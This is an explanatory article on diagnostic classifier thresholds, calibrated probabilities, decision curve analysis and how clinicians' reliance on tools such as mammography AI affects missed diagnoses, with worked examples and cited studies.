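# Classifier thresholds and predicted probabilities as aids to clinical diagnosis: their effect on missed diagnoses and on clinicians' decisions

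## Thresholds, predicted probabilities and the clinician who decides

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns a number, the score, which tends to be higher in people with a particular disease than in people without it. The data may be a few blood results, a heart tracing or an X-ray image. Developers build the program from the records of patients whose diagnosis they know. In logistic regression, an older method, the program multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means finding the weights that produce the closest match to the recorded diagnoses. A neural network does something similar through many layers of weighted sums and can start from a raw image.

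A tool needs a threshold as well as a score to sort patients into groups. It flags every patient who scores at or above the threshold as positive and leaves the rest unflagged. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 unflagged women, 20 had a malignant tumour and 296 had a benign one.

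Five standard measures follow from those counts.

- Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease: 434 of 894, or 49%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool leaves unflagged: 296 of 460, or 64%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.
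- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it: 296 of 316, or 94%.

Machine-learning papers call sensitivity "recall", but screening programmes use the same word for the share of everyone screened, healthy or not, whom they call back for more tests. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Performance indicator 3* puts recall in this second sense at 10.6% for women attending their first breast screening round in 2023 and 3.8% for later rounds. A recall of 4% is ordinary for a screening programme, but a classifier with a recall of 4% would miss 96% of cases. Using "sensitivity" for the first meaning and "called back" for the second avoids confusing the two.

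### What moving the threshold does

In an invented example, a tool assesses 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, a prevalence of 2%. The hospital can run the tool at either of two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Patients with the disease, flagged | 140 | 180 |
| Patients with the disease, not flagged | 60 | 20 |
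| False alarms | 490 | 1,960 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 8% |

Lowering the threshold finds 40 more patients but causes 1,470 more false alarms, about 37 for each additional patient found. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm.

Commercial tools show the same pattern. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, followed up women whose screening mammograms had gone through Transpara, a program that scores each examination from 1 to 98 and classes it as low, intermediate or elevated risk. Among 19,287 women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy clip, 164 had cancer. Flagging only elevated scores gives 595 flags and a sensitivity of 49.4%. Flagging intermediate scores as well raises these to 6,963 and 92.1%, but lowers the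 positive predictive value from 13.6% to 2.2%.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. In the invented example, the high threshold is the point at 5% false alarms and 70% sensitivity, and the low threshold is the point at 20% and 90%. Each point on the curve represents a pair of sensitivity and specificity, called an operating point. Changing the threshold moves the tool along its curve, but raising the curve takes a better classifier. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for a classifier no better than chance, 1 for a perfect one and 0.91 for ADNEX.

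Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. By Bayes' theorem,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

*Evaluating Models*, a teaching chapter on clinical prediction, applies the formula to a test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When half of the patients have the disease, 95% of positive results are correct. At a prevalence of 1%, the figure falls to 16.1%, and at 0.1% to 1.9%. ADNEX's 72% therefore depends heavily on the high prevalence in its study group, where nearly half of the tumours were malignant.

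*The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* points out that a test's sensitivity and specificity are fixed only if the disease alone affects the result. In practice other things affect it too, although textbooks often treat both measures as fixed. Ambinder's group found that elevated scores raised false alarms in 2.7% of healthy women without earlier procedures and in 5.9% of those who had had breast surgery, which can leave distortions that resemble a tumour. A threshold that suits one hospital may also not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites of Britain's National Health Service, the data differed enough from the earlier test set that the threshold needed recalibration.

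### What a calibrated probability adds

A flag divides patients into only two groups, and the risk of disease can vary widely within each. At the low threshold in the invented example, 2,140 patients are flagged. Of these, 630 would also have passed the high threshold, and 22% of them have the disease. The other 1,510 have scores between the two thresholds, and only 40 of them (2.6%) have it. A clinician who sees only the flag cannot tell these higher-risk and lower-risk patients apart, but could do so with a predicted probability, which is the model's estimate of the chance that a patient has the disease.

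It does so only if it is calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% chance of disease should have it. Many scores are not calibrated, or were never meant to be. Transpara's elevated band runs from 75 to 98, which a hurried reader could take to mean at least a 75% chance of cancer. In that band, 13.6% of examinations contained cancer among the women without earlier procedures, and only 5.5% among the women with earlier surgery. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the same program also reports a score from 1 to 10, which its makers set so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. A 10 puts an examination in about the top tenth but gives no direct estimate of the chance of cancer. *Is a score enough?*, a commentary on such scores in radiology, objects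 that they vary between systems and that little is known about how the systems generate them.

Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave the area under its ROC curve at 0.91, because the order of the patients would not change, but every woman with cancer would appear to be safe. The model's actual error was much smaller, with 23% more cancers among the 894 women than its probabilities implied.

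Errors of this kind matter most when a clinic applies a threshold to the probability itself. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that ranked British patients almost equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.771 and 0.776. At a threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206. Calibration can also worsen when a model is used in a new setting. A model from a university hospital, where the disease is common, will tend to give probabilities that are too high in a district hospital where it is rarer.

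### Where the clinician comes in

In most current uses, a clinician considers the tool's output and makes the diagnosis. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*) treat these tools as an optional aid whose findings the radiologist may accept or overrule without giving reasons in the report. Hospitals have combined the tool and the clinician in several ways, and the differences affect what a threshold can do.

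The simplest arrangement is to show the output while the clinician assesses the case, which radiologists call concurrent reading. It needs no threshold. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of mammography tools, and in two of them radiologists saw marks on the image and a continuous score with no cut-off. Other displays also give a verdict. In an experiment reported in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists saw an abnormality score from 0 to 100, marks on any suspicious area that scored at least 10, and a positive or negative verdict with the threshold at 40. The score had a percentage sign beside it, which made it look like a probability.

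Alternatively, the software can show its output only after the clinician has read the scan and formed a view. The clinician then decides whether to revise that view. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, calls software used this way a "second reader".

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and a tool described as a "second reader" usually replaces one of them. Its threshold then determines whether its reading counts as positive or negative. Most often, a disagreement between the tool and the remaining radiologist goes to another radiologist or a consensus meeting. In a simpler version, programmes call the woman back if either reading is positive. The radiologist need not see the tool's output before deciding. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*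 describes how radiologists read without it in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study that added the tool to two human readers. Where the tool replaces a reader, a cancer that both it and the radiologist miss may get no further human reading. Under both workflows in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, no second person reads the mammogram if the tool and the first radiologist agree that the woman need not be called back.

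Tools can also sort cases into queues, and American regulation defines a narrow form of this for urgent scans. Under *Product Classification*, the US Food and Drug Administration's catalogue of device types, triage software may notify clinicians or move a case up the list but may not pass on anything else from its analysis. The rule itself, which FindLaw reproduces, adds that the software does not mark the image or remove cases from the queue. Unflagged patients wait for an ordinary reading.

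Screening programmes have tried stronger forms of sorting. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10 out of 10 and one radiologist read the rest, so a person still read every mammogram. Several of the other studies that Sossavi and her co-authors reviewed simulated a gate-keeper, which classes the lowest-scoring examinations as normal with no human reading. Any cancer the gate-keeper classes as normal is a missed diagnosis, because no radiologist sees the examination. *Sequential Clinical Decision Making* describes a similar problem in a simulation of two-stage assessment, in which 240 of 5,000 people would go on to have a rare and serious event. A threshold of 10% at the first stage discharged 80 of these 240, so the second assessment could find at most 160, however good it was.

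*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a software safety net used in the German screening programme. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without help from the safety net. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software has rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert shows the suspicious location, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Of 260,739 examinations, 3,959 scored high enough to trigger the alert, and radiologists saw it on 2,233. The software also tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the case.

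Queues, votes and safety nets all use thresholds, and the clinician receives a flag, a category or an alert. A probability has an obvious place only in a display shown during or after the assessment, and the breast-screening tools described here mostly show a score there instead.

In *Explore AI Diagnostic Performance*, a tutorial for clinicians, Ravi, Youssef and colleagues give the usual argument for a low threshold: "High recall means fewer missed diagnoses." That is true when the tool acts alone, but when a clinician makes the final decision, the patients the tool misses can differ from those whose diagnosis is missed in the end. All 24,427 women in the Transpara study, including those with earlier procedures, had 205 cancers between them. The tool gave 17 of the cancers a low score, and radiologists found 9 of those anyway. It gave the other 188 an intermediate or elevated score, and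 radiologists missed 10 of them. In 7 of those 10, the tool had marked a different part of the breast.

The same can happen in the invented example. At the high threshold, a careful clinician may find some of the 60 patients the tool does not flag, but not if automation bias, the habit of giving a tool's output too much weight, makes the missing flag seem reassuring. At the low threshold, the clinician must work through 2,140 flags, more than nine in ten of them false, and may dismiss some of the 180 correct ones. What clinicians do with the output determines how many of the 40 additional patients receive a diagnosis and whether showing a probability would change that number.

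## Decision theory: where to set the threshold when a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Choosing between the two thresholds in the invented example means weighing 40 more patients found against 1,470 more false alarms. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate this trade-off, starting with one patient and a clinician who can either act or do nothing. Acting can mean giving a drug, but in diagnosis it more often means ordering the next test, such as a biopsy.

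### The threshold probability

Suppose the patient has a probability p of having the disease. If the disease is present, acting brings a benefit B compared with doing nothing. A clinician who does nothing forgoes that benefit, so B is also the harm of a miss. If the disease is absent, acting does a harm C, such as the pain and risk of an unnecessary biopsy. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × C. It is the better choice when

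p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + B).

The fraction C / (C + B) is the threshold probability, the chance of disease at which acting and not acting are equally good for the patient. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, B is 19 times C, so the threshold probability is 1/20, or 5%. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it is 50%.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, so a clinician can state that ratio without putting a value on either. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten would be unnecessary, so this doctor counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, which gives a threshold probability of 10%. *Applicability Area* (Liu, Wei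 and Lehmann, 2023) suggests that giving antibiotics to 50 patients who do not need them might be acceptable if it saves one patient from dying of an untreated infection, which gives a threshold of about 2%.

The benefit B depends on how well the treatment works. In another example from Vickers and his co-authors, a drug that prevents heart attacks causes, in 1% of patients, a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents one heart attack in ten, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% gain from it. If it prevents two in ten, the threshold probability falls to 5%.

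Pauker and Kassirer introduced the threshold model to medicine in 1975. It implies that a test is useful only if its result can move the patient's probability of disease across the threshold. In an example from a National Academies Press book, the chance of disease after an exercise test is 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A physician whose threshold is 50% would treat the patient either way and can skip the test.

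Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, then derived two separate thresholds for a clinician who can also order a test. Below the "testing" threshold, the clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the clinician should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. If the test itself does no harm, the formulas, in the form that Liu and colleagues use, come down to

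testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × C / [(1 − specificity) × C + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = specificity × C / [specificity × C + (1 − sensitivity) × B].

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the invented tool at its high threshold is worth using in groups where between 0.4% and 14% of patients have the disease. Below that range, even a flagged patient has less than a 5% chance of having the disease, and above it, even an unflagged patient has more than a 5% chance. The hospital's prevalence of 2% is within the range. A test with risks of its own would be worth using over a narrower range.

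### Net benefit and decision curves

To compare two thresholds, a hospital has to add up gains and losses over all its patients. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a measure called net benefit. With N patients and a threshold probability p,

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p).

The factor p / (1 − p) equals C / B and weights false alarms against patients found. At a threshold probability of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one patient found. In the invented example, the high threshold finds 140 patients and causes 490 false alarms among 10,000 people, which gives a net benefit of 0.0140 − 0.0490/19 = 0.0114. This is equivalent to finding 114 patients in 10,000 with no false alarms. The low threshold finds 180 patients and causes 1,960 false alarms, which gives a net benefit of 0.0180 − 0.1960/19 = 0.0077.

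| Threshold probability | False alarms that equal one miss | High threshold | Low threshold | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.0086 | −0.0038 | −0.0889 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.0114 | 0.0077 | −0.0316 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.0130 | 0.0140 | 0.0000 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 0.0139 | 0.0176 | 0.0180 |

Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero, so the high threshold is the best of these options at threshold probabilities of 10% and 5%, and the low threshold is the best at 2%. The low threshold produces 36.75 extra false alarms for each additional patient found, so it is better than the high threshold only if a miss is at least about 37 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold probability below 2.6%.

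That 2.6% is also the chance of disease among the patients whom only the lower threshold flags, so lowering the threshold is justified only if a 2.6% chance is high enough to act on. The positive predictive value of the whole flagged group can mislead a clinician whose threshold probability is 5%. At the low threshold it is 8%, which looks acceptable, but the patients whom the high threshold would also have flagged raise that average.

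A decision curve plots a model's net benefit against the threshold probability, alongside lines for acting on everyone and on nobody. Readers can compare the lines across the range of thresholds that reasonable clinicians and patients might hold. In a hypothetical study of men with a raised blood marker for prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues find that a prediction model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where it is better to biopsy everyone. They doubt that such a low threshold could be right for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but think it might be right for a skin biopsy.

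Van Calster and colleagues asked clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model that can help to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. The discussions produced a range of risk thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, one missed malignancy counts as much as 19 unnecessary advanced operations, and at 40% it counts as much as 1.5. Across the whole range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for every woman or for none. At 10%, the usually recommended threshold, its net benefit was 0.44, while the study's counts give 0.43 for advanced surgery on every woman. The difference is small because nearly half of the women had a malignant tumour, so advanced surgery for everyone already had a high net benefit.

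### Youden's index, F1 and the default of 0.5

Developers often pick a threshold with a formula that leaves harms out. In the invented example, common formulas point in different directions.

| | Flag nobody | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 94.5% | 80.2% |
| Youden's index | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is the share of patients whom the tool classifies correctly. It gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, and with a rare disease it can be highest when the tool flags nobody. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers. At the conference on health, researchers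 more often reported the area under the ROC curve, which does not indicate where to set the threshold. Flores and her co-authors point out that in prostate cancer screening, weighting misses and false alarms equally would imply that erectile dysfunction after needless treatment is half as bad as death.

Flagging patients whose predicted probability is at least 0.5 is also based on the assumption that the two harms are equal, because C / (C + B) is 0.5 only when they are. A threshold of 0.5 is almost always too high for a dangerous disease with a safe follow-up test.

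Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so it gives the two measures equal weight. In this example, that makes a miss 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because healthy patients outnumber patients with the disease by 49 to 1. Losing one percentage point of sensitivity means missing 2 patients, while losing one point of specificity means 98 false alarms. The implied threshold probability is always the prevalence, here 2%, and at that threshold net benefit equals the prevalence multiplied by Youden's index. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (2010) objects that the implied ratio therefore changes with the population. If the same tool moved to a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, Youden's index would still be higher at the low threshold, but a miss would count as only 9 false alarms.

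F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives, so a missed patient and a false alarm add the same amount to the denominator. The formula omits healthy patients whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 performance measures by two criteria. First, a measure should give the best expected result to a model whose probabilities are correct. Second, it should assess either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, and if it assesses decisions, it should weigh the harms properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both.

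They also object to fixing a minimum sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. In the invented example, the hospital would have to use the low threshold to meet that minimum, and so treat a miss as at least 37 times as bad as a false alarm. With a better or worse classifier, the same minimum would imply a different ratio.

### When the probabilities are wrong

With a calibrated model, the best threshold on the predicted probability is the threshold probability. A hospital that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should flag everyone with a predicted risk of 5% or above. If the model predicts twice each patient's true risk, someone given 5% has a 2.5% chance of disease, and flagging at 5% treats a miss as 39 times as bad as a false alarm. If the model predicts half the true risk, the same threshold fails to flag patients whose true risk is between 5% and 10%, although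 the hospital should flag them.

Van Calster and colleagues report a real case of such a shift. ADNEX underestimated risk in the 894 women, and when the researchers counted a missed malignancy as nine unnecessary operations, total harm was lowest at a threshold of 6% instead of 10%. They then recalibrated the model by refitting its probabilities to match the observed cancers, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. Accuracy and F1 got worse even though the probabilities had improved, which is another reason not to choose a model or a threshold by those measures.

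Steps that developers take during training can cause much larger errors. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, which inflames the blood vessels. Aneurysms of the size it predicts are rare, so the developers oversampled children who had them. Before correction, the model predicted about 18 times as many cases as occurred. A single adjustment to the model's intercept corrected the total, but the highest predicted probabilities remained too high.

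In *Multi-Channel Postoperative MRI and Deep Transfer Learning to Distinguish Glioblastoma Recurrence* (2026), the error went the other way, and the predicted probabilities that this brain tumour had recurred were too low. Recurrences made up 78% of the cases, and the developers gave them less weight in training. In one group of cases, the average predicted probability was 33%, but the tumour had come back in 75%. A clinician who acted only on probabilities above 50% would have missed all of those recurrences.

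Calibration errors can make a tool worse than having no tool. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a tool's net benefit can fall below that of acting on nobody if it overestimates risk, mainly when the threshold probability is above the prevalence. It can also fall below that of acting on everyone if the tool underestimates risk and the threshold probability is below the prevalence.

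A hospital can recalibrate the model's probabilities to its own patients, or leave them unchanged and tune the threshold on archived cases. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical work by others showing that picking the best threshold is equivalent to recalibrating the model. Both methods need local records with known diagnoses, but only recalibration helps a clinician who sees the probability itself.

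### When follow-up is limited

Net benefit treats the decision about each patient as independent of the others. This assumption fails when a clinic has a fixed number of biopsy slots or scanner hours. Flores and her co-authors explain that if the clinic can follow up only K patients, the decisions depend on one another, and the tool must choose which K to put forward.

Suppose the hospital in the invented example can follow up 1,000 patients, but the low threshold flags 2,140. If staff work down the list in order of score, they reach all 630 patients above the high threshold and 370 of the others, and find about 150 patients with the disease. If they see only who is flagged, not the scores, and pick 1,000 at random, they find about 84, fewer than the 140 they would have found with the high threshold. Once more patients are flagged than the hospital can follow up, lowering the threshold further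 cannot help, however harmful a missed case is, and the hospital needs more capacity or a better classifier.

*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) describes a programme whose developers show each clinical team the number of alerts, the positive predictive value and the sensitivity at several thresholds. The team then weighs performance against what its staff can manage. One option is to fix the number of alerts per true case at 2 or 3. The invented tool would exceed that limit at both thresholds, with 4.5 alerts per true case at the high one and 12 at the low one. Such a limit is a sensible way to protect staff time, but it does not account for the harm of a missed case. A team that adopts it for a lethal disease may accept misses that patients would not accept if they knew the figures.

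### The threshold probabilities clinicians use

The theory lets clinicians and patients decide the ratio of harms, and researchers have tried to find out what ratios clinicians apply. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians in the United States and Switzerland short online case descriptions in which the probability of disease varied at random. For each case, the clinician ruled the disease out, ordered tests or ruled it in. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probabilities of disease at which clinicians began to test and to treat.

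For influenza, American physicians began to test at a 4.5% probability of disease and Swiss physicians at 32%. They began to treat at 55% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. For acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, the Americans began to test at 3.8% and the Swiss at 0.7%, which could also be due to chance. The Americans began to treat at 76% and the Swiss at 58%. Neither group was consistently more cautious, and the researchers suggest that differences between the two health systems may explain the results. The method is sensitive to wording, and the researchers could not easily interpret the results from the cases of deep vein thrombosis and urinary infection.

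Clinicians respond to the burdens and harms of acting. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (2022) used the same method with American clinicians seeing patients remotely. They needed a higher probability before seeking more information, probably because this now meant asking the patient to come in. The probability at which they treated stayed close to the earlier 55%. In *How do physicians decide to treat* (2014), fewer of the 41 physicians chose treatment as its benefit shrank relative to its harm. Individuals still differ widely. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (2010), some physicians recommended treatment for most of the simulated patients with raised eye pressure, and others for almost none.

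Physicians' actions can also differ from what they say. Guidelines recommend drugs to prevent blood clots only for hospital patients at "high risk", without giving a number. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, compared several ways of choosing that number. They surveyed 214 physicians and examined the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals, using a prediction model to estimate each patient's risk of a clot.

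| Source of the threshold | Risk of a clot | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' survey answers | 5.4% | under 4% |
| Standard points score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Prescribing records | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30% |
| Youden's index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Any net gain in health, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |

The survey figure comes from asking physicians how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. When physicians were asked directly what risk counts as high, their median answer was 5%. The two medians agree closely, but in an earlier version of the paper, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2024) report almost no correlation between a physician's answers to the two questions (r = −0.05). Many of the physicians may not have had a stable threshold probability.

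To estimate a threshold from the prescribing records, the researchers took the predicted risk at which half of the patients received the drug, reasoning that physicians were evenly divided there. The result, 1.25%, is about a quarter of the threshold the physicians stated, but it is only a rough summary of their behaviour. About 61% of the patients received the drug and only 26% had a predicted risk of 1.25% or more, so at least a third of all patients received it at a lower risk. Youden's index gave a threshold close to the cost-effectiveness figure, but this is little evidence in its favour. The index implies a threshold probability equal to the prevalence, and about 1% of these patients developed a clot, so the threshold was bound to be near 1%.

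Clinicians who weigh missed cases and false alarms in the same way may still use different threshold probabilities because they differ in skill. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, modelled radiologists' diagnoses of pneumonia. The model suggests that radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false diagnosis, and that less skilled radiologists sensibly compensate by diagnosing it on weaker evidence. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in their decisions. According to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, the study covered 4.67 million chest X-rays from emergency rooms for American veterans, and the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases.

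### The assumption behind the calculation

Every net benefit figure above assumes that clinicians act on all flagged patients and no one else. If the tool displays a probability instead of a flag, the figures assume that clinicians act whenever it exceeds their threshold probability. If clinicians dismiss correct flags or find some of the unflagged patients themselves, the threshold from the formula may not be the best one for the tool. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* (2021), a study of alerts for palliative care, assumes instead that clinicians can also act without an alert where appropriate. This lowers the tool's estimated value, because patients whom routine care would have reached anyway no longer count as a benefit of the tool.

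The clot study gives a reason to doubt the assumption in practice. For the 2024 version, Mittman and colleagues used a period when the hospitals' ordering system included a risk calculator that labelled patients as high-risk from 0.75%. Physicians who used the calculator did not adopt its threshold, since they were already giving the drug to half of the patients at a predicted risk of 0.55%. Overall, they gave it to 48% of their patients, while physicians who declined to use the calculator gave it to 76%. Physicians chose for themselves whether to use the calculator, so it may not have caused this difference.

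## Theory of joint performance: why a more sensitive tool may not make the clinician miss less

Net benefit treats the tool's flags as final decisions. To work out how many diagnoses a clinician and a tool miss between them, a hospital needs two more numbers, both for patients who have the disease. The first, h1, is the share of flagged patients whom the clinician identifies. The second, h0, is the share of unflagged patients whom the clinician identifies. If s is the tool's sensitivity, the clinician's sensitivity when using the tool, or assisted sensitivity, is

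assisted sensitivity = s × h1 + (1 − s) × h0.

The equation holds by arithmetic for any clinician and any tool. In the Transpara follow-up by Ambinder's group, if intermediate and elevated scores both count as flags, clinicians caught 95% of the cancers the tool flagged (h1) and 53% of those it didn't (h0). Their assisted sensitivity was 91%, about the same as the tool's own 92%.

### From the ideal case to a realistic one

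Suppose clinicians at the invented hospital find 80% of patients with the disease without help. They accept every flag, so h1 is 100%. They assess unflagged patients as well as they would without the tool, and their errors are independent of the tool's, so h0 is 80%. Assisted sensitivity is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94% at the high threshold and 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 98% at the low one. Among the 200 patients with the disease, missed diagnoses fall from 12 to 4. Lowering the threshold flags 40 more of these patients, but the clinicians would have found 32 of them anyway, so the gain is only 8 even in this ideal case.

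Clinicians who accepted every flag at the low threshold would also send 1,960 healthy patients for follow-up. In practice they accept only some flags, and the result depends on which ones. The values of h1 and h0 below are illustrative.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's sensitivity (s) | 70% | 90% |
| Flagged patients identified (h1) | 92% | 85% |
| Unflagged patients identified (h0) | 60% | 45% |
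| Assisted sensitivity | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| Missed diagnoses among 200 patients | 35 | 38 |

The tool's sensitivity has risen by 20 percentage points, but the clinicians miss slightly more patients. Most of the harm comes from the fall in h1. At the low threshold the tool flags nine in ten patients with the disease, so a one-point fall in h1 lowers assisted sensitivity nine times as much as a one-point fall in h0. Even if h0 had stayed at 60%, assisted sensitivity would have been only 82.5%.

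*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula that breaks these rates down further. It assumes independent errors and uses the probability that a person who is wrong takes correct advice and the probability that a person who is right takes wrong advice. For patients with the disease, the formula and the illustrative figures imply that at the high threshold clinicians accept 60% of the flags on patients they would otherwise have missed and, when the tool raises no flag, drop 25% of their own correct findings. At the low threshold they accept only 25% of those flags and drop 44% of those findings.

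The same paper models an alternative in which a clinician and the tool decide separately and a second clinician settles any disagreement. If both clinicians find 80% of patients with the disease, this arrangement finds 86% at the high threshold and 93% at the low one. The lower threshold helps here because the first clinician never sees the tool's output. But the calculation assumes that the second clinician remains just as good when assessing only disputed cases.

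### Harder cases or false reassurance

A low h0 can have two causes. The patients whom the tool misses may be harder for anyone to diagnose, or the clinician may look less carefully or demand stronger evidence because the tool raised no flag. Better training or a different display might correct the second cause but not the first.

Suppose the clinicians, working without the tool, find 122 of the 140 patients whom the high threshold flags and 38 of the 60 it misses. They then find 80% of all the patients but only 63% of those the tool misses. If h0 is 60% when they use the tool, it is 20 points below their overall unaided rate. False reassurance explains 3 of those points, and the difficulty of the cases explains the other 17. If their unaided rate among those 60 patients had been 80%, false reassurance would explain all 20 points. Separating the effects of false reassurance and difficulty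 therefore requires an unaided assessment of the same patients.

A person and a program gain much less from combining their answers when they find the same cases difficult. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) tested this with people and programs classifying everyday images. Combining their answers raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points where their errors were weakly correlated. Where the correlation was above a critical level, the gain was 0.3 points, which could be chance. A radiologist and a program are likely to make correlated errors when they assess the same faint shadow on a mammogram.

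Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people made less effort when a tool's prediction appeared certain. In their online fact-checking experiment, participants nevertheless gave the predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 people without medical training to search mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. A simulated tool flagged 20 of the 30 cancers. Participants needed stronger evidence to report a cancer on an unflagged image. They also missed more cancers overall when every image carried a verdict, such as "Cancer Absent", than when the tool gave a message only to flag a cancer. The experiment had no unaided condition, so it could not measure how far h0 fell below normal. Reader experiments with clinicians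 have measured that drop more directly.

### How far a sensible clinician should shift

Signal detection theory describes how a person should respond to a flag. Each patient gives the clinician an impression of disease, which tends to be stronger when the patient has the disease. The clinician diagnoses disease when the impression exceeds the clinician's own threshold, called the criterion. Skill, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from sick and healthy patients, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the criterion reduces misses but increases false alarms, without changing skill.

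Meyer and Kuchar (2020) show in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that a person with an alarm should use a lower criterion after an alert than when there is none. In their example, the person and the alarm both have a d′ of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The best criterion for the person working alone is −0.69, on a scale where zero is midway between the signal and noise averages. With the alarm, it drops to −1.32 after an alert and rises to 0.31 when there is no alert.

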